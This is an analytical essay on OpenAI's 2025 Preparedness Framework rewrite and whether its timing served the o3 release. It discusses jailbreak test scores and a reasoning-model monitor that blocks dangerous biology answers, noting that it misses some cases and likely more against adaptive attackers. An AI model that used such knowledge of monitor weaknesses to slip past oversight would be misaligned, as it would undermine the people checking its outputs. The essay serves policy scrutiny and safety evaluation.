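In May 2025 OpenAI extended GPT-4.1 beyond developers to paying ChatGPT users. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all ChatGPT users, including those on the free tier. According to VentureBeat, Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote that the company had planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API "but you all wanted it in chatgpt".

On 14 May, thirty days after GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with safety test scores for its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company planned to update it periodically, whereas system cards give results only at launch.

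VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 avoided unsafe answers in 99% of the standard tests and 86% of the harder ones. The model scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. OpenAI has scored StrongReject in two ways, counting either all the jailbreaks or only the most effective tenth. GPT-4o got 0.89 by the first method and 0.37 by the second, stricter one. GPT-4.5 got 0.34 by the stricter method. If GPT-4.1's 0.23 also came from the stricter method, as seems likely, the model was somewhat easier to jailbreak than its predecessors.

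None of these scores measures whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Later tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models, including GPT-4.1, did not measure this either. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the tests' four subjects as jailbreaks, hallucination, deceptive behaviour and how models rank conflicting instructions.

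The move into ChatGPT also came after Version 2 had taken effect. If "major" refers to the number of users, giving GPT-4.1 mini to everyone on ChatGPT was surely a major deployment, and OpenAI was obliged to publish its Preparedness results. It had no such obligation if the word refers to new capabilities. This second reading fits the rest of Version 2 better, but OpenAI could have made the meaning clear in one sentence.

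### Testing o3 before Version 2 was public

OpenAI was testing o3 and o4-mini before it published the rules it used to rate them. It wrote that it ran scalable evaluations "throughout training and on intermediate post-trained checkpoints", then a final round on the versions it planned to release. This work must have begun well before 15 April, since METR alone spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints.

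The early tests don't prove that staff were already following Version 2. OpenAI had described the same procedure in almost the same sentence in GPT-4.5's system card, but called the tests "automated preparedness evaluations". Much of the testing system in Version 2 was therefore what OpenAI already did under the beta, with a new name.

Two other details are better evidence that staff used Version 2 before OpenAI published it. First, OpenAI tested helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini, which fit Version 2's testing method slightly better than the version of deep research it had tested earlier, which lacked final safety training. Second, the Safety Advisory Group had to decide whether the models reached High as Version 2 defines it, and OpenAI had to explain the decision in the system card. OpenAI could hardly have done all this in the one day between the two publications, so staff probably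 had a nearly final draft by early April.

### Whether OpenAI could have released o3 under the beta

Under the beta, OpenAI could launch o3 and o4-mini only if they scored Medium or below after mitigation. Deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, met that limit and is the best guide to o3's likely ratings. But o3 had improved since then, so it might have scored High in at least one category.

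| Category in the beta | Deep research | Evidence about o3 | Likely rating for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Lower hacking scores than deep research achieved with web access | Medium |
| CBRN | Medium | OpenAI described its abilities in words it had used for Medium models | Medium, with a gap in the evidence |
| Persuasion | Medium | No published tests | Probably Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Good at well-specified programming, poor at open-ended research | Medium |

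Cybersecurity is the easiest case. Without web access, o3 scored lower at all three levels of hacking challenge than deep research had with web access, and deep research was still below High even with those inflated scores.

Under the beta, a model also rated High if it could carry out a whole attack on well-defended targets when given a detailed strategy. To get through OpenAI's cyber range, o3 needed part of the solution as code, which is more help than a strategy. The networks in the range were also not well defended.

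The **biology** rating is less certain. In February, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" and that this met its Medium threshold. The system card for o3 and o4-mini describes those models in the same words but omits the statement about the Medium threshold. On this evidence, o3 would also have been rated Medium.

However, Version 2 dropped the beta's second criterion for High, which a model met if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one. In Version 2, novel biological threats appear only at Critical, where the expert criterion requires a highly dangerous one. This change follows from OpenAI's new definition of High as a significant increase in existing types of risk, but the change log does not mention it. A model that helped an expert design a new but fairly weak pathogen would have been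 High on 14 April but might not have been on 15 April.

OpenAI had commissioned a study of this ability in its deep research model. Experts from Signature Science, a biosecurity contractor, used the version without safety training to try to design new biological threats. They found it clearly better than o1, but none of the 31 designs they analysed reached the High risk level, and the model could not produce answers that were both novel and technically feasible. OpenAI reported no such study for o3, so the first question for anyone who suspects that the company changed its rules to get o3 past them is whether it carried one out.

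Even a High result would probably not have stopped the release, because o3's refusals would have lowered its score in the beta's retest. But a High result would have required OpenAI to tighten its security against theft.

On **model autonomy**, o3 seems to have been further from High than its results on OpenAI pull requests might suggest. It reproduced 44% of a set of real pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code, but a person had written out the changes that each task required. The beta's example of a High task is also an OpenAI pull request, but an open-ended one that trains a new model to get better at editing code. OpenAI had rated deep research Medium because it could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks", and it used the same phrase for o3 and o4-mini.

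Persuasion is the category in which the beta could most plausibly have held the models back. OpenAI's main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human graders scored replies by people and by models. Deep research, like OpenAI's other recent models, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers. OpenAI considered anything above the 95th percentile far better than human, and there is no particular reason to think o3 had passed that threshold.

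But OpenAI's second reason for not worrying about deep research was that the model was slow, expensive to run and subject to low usage limits, which made it poorly suited to a mass campaign. That reason was much weaker for o4-mini, a smaller model that developers could use through the API. Safety training would not have offset a high score on the Reddit test either, because OpenAI's models did not refuse to write the arguments.

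OpenAI could very probably have released o3 and o4-mini under the beta framework. The chance that the old rules would have seriously delayed them seems to be at most one in twenty. Most of that chance comes from the persuasion category, for which there are no results to check.

### What Version 2 changed for o3

The new framework changed what OpenAI reported about o3 more than whether it could release it. Compared with the card for deep research, the card for o3 and o4-mini lacks:

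- a persuasion rating and the three persuasion tests, one of which measured how often a model posing as a con artist could get GPT-4o to hand over money;
- the two sets of questions on nuclear and radiological weapons, 309 questions in all;
- OpenAI's own tests of whether a model can acquire resources, such as by setting up a server to run another AI model;
- an overall risk level.

METR's work partly made up for the missing tests of autonomy. Nothing in the card made up for the missing persuasion tests.

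OpenAI also added a safeguard that neither version of the framework required for a model below High. A second reasoning model checked o3's and o4-mini's conversations for dangerous biology and could block their answers. OpenAI tested it on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had collected over about a thousand hours, and it missed four. The test did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, so the monitor would probably miss more from a determined person. The safeguard fits Version 2's instruction to start work on protections when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But the safeguard did not depend on the new framework, because OpenAI had already used a similar monitor for GPT-4o's image generation.

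### Did OpenAI need the new rules to release o3?

o3's likely ratings provide little evidence that it failed a rule in the beta that Version 2 removed. We would expect such a failure if OpenAI published Version 2 on 15 April because it could not otherwise release o3.

The history of the revision also fits this explanation badly. From 12 February until early April, OpenAI's public position was that it would not release o3 as a separate model. So for most of the time it is known to have been revising the framework, OpenAI had no public plan for the release that the framework supposedly had to permit. But it did plan to build o3 into GPT-5, so it would have had to rate the technology eventually.

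OpenAI also had doubts about the persuasion category before the April launch. In the deep research card of 25 February, it wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion", because real influence campaigns depend on how people distribute and personalise content as well as how persuasive it is. OpenAI rated deep research Medium in the same card, so it was rethinking the category without any published sign that o3 was about to exceed the limit.

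The explanation is more plausible if OpenAI's motive was to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI reported no misuse-specific fine-tuning of o3, although the beta framework had promised such tests. The promise had not stopped it from releasing o3-mini without one, but after the Financial Times drew attention to the gap on 11 April, doing the same with o3 would have looked worse. Version 2 dropped the promise one day before o3 came out.

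Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told CyberScoop that it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off". The Financial Times story came too late to have caused the revision, which had been under way for at least two months. No public evidence rules out that the story affected the date or the final wording.

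If OpenAI was preparing for a model that would need the new rules, ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High that July, is a better candidate than o3. But OpenAI could have published the rules in May or June and still had them ready for ChatGPT agent.

### Did OpenAI finish the rules in time to govern o3?

OpenAI may simply have wanted the new framework in place for its next major release. That would explain why it published Version 2 shortly before the launch and wrote the system card in the new terms. Staff would also have needed to work from a draft beforehand, which they probably did.

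This explanation also accounts for why OpenAI published the new framework before the launch instead of a week later. A system card that reported three Tracked Categories would have confused readers who could not look up what those categories meant. If OpenAI had used the beta framework for o3 instead, it would have published a persuasion rating for its newest models and then abolished the category a few days later. On 4 April, Altman promised the models in a couple of weeks, which gave staff a fairly firm deadline.

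In an appendix on safeguards against misaligned models, the description of "value alignment" appears twice in a row, the first time in the middle of an entry about a different subject. This is weak evidence that they worked quickly, because long documents often contain mistakes like this.

This explanation doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. OpenAI might have hurried to publish because it thought the new rules were better, or because it wanted to launch o3 without a persuasion rating. Either way, it would have published Version 2 just before the launch and written the card in the new terms. Internal records could help show which motive it had. In Version 2, OpenAI promised to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions. If the group was already judging o3 by the new thresholds in March, the framework was probably close to finished before the launch date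 was set, which would make a last-minute change to help o3 less likely.

### Did OpenAI choose the date to avoid attention?

Companies sometimes release unwelcome news when reporters are busy or away. If OpenAI was doing this, it would probably have published the framework quietly, perhaps late on a Friday, without contacting the press, and the framework would have received little coverage. Launches on the days before and after would also have helped draw attention away from it, since most technology reporters would rather write about a new model than a policy document.

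Only the launches fit the idea that OpenAI was trying to bury the document. OpenAI published it on Tuesday 15 April with its own blog post, and one of the company's safety researchers gave Axios an interview for a story that ran the same day. Good Friday, three days later, would have been a better day to bury it. Stein-Perlman's critical reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also appeared that Tuesday, as did a favourable report by the financial news site Investing.com, *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Investing.com report took its headline from OpenAI's own description of the change and mentioned that Altman had recently faced questions about safety at TED.

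Coverage of the framework also continued when o3 launched. That day, Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune (2025) that several experts had praised OpenAI on social media for publishing the framework at all, and for paying more attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

OpenAI may still have been glad that o3 gave people something else to discuss. But if it wanted to keep any changes quiet, leaving them out of the log was more effective than publishing that week. OpenAI announced the removal of persuasion, so readers knew about it within hours, but they learned about the fine-tuning promise because Adler and Stein-Perlman compared the two texts.

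### Was it a coincidence?

OpenAI released models so often in early 2025 that almost any date would have been fairly close to a launch. The 133 days from the release of o1 on 5 December 2024 to that of o3 on 16 April 2025 include seven release dates. Six of the 133 days fell the day before a release, so a date picked at random had about a one in 22 chance of being one of them. It had about a one in eight chance of being within a day of a release.

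A one in 22 coincidence is unlikely but not extraordinary, especially when people noticed the pattern only afterwards. If OpenAI wanted the framework in place for o3, it would have published it in the last week or so before the launch, and the chance of it choosing the final day was perhaps one in five. On these rough numbers, the publication date is about four times as likely if OpenAI deliberately linked the framework to o3 as it is if the timing was a coincidence.

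The documents link Version 2 to o3 much more clearly than the dates do. OpenAI named o3 in Version 2 and wrote o3's system card under that version, and the same Safety Advisory Group reviewed the o3 results and oversaw the framework. The people involved must have known that the two documents would come out close together.

The release of GPT-4.1 the day before the rewrite, by contrast, could easily have been a coincidence. OpenAI did not mention the model in Version 2 or in the blog post, did not rate it under either version as far as the public record shows, and had little to gain from releasing it before the rewrite rather than after it.
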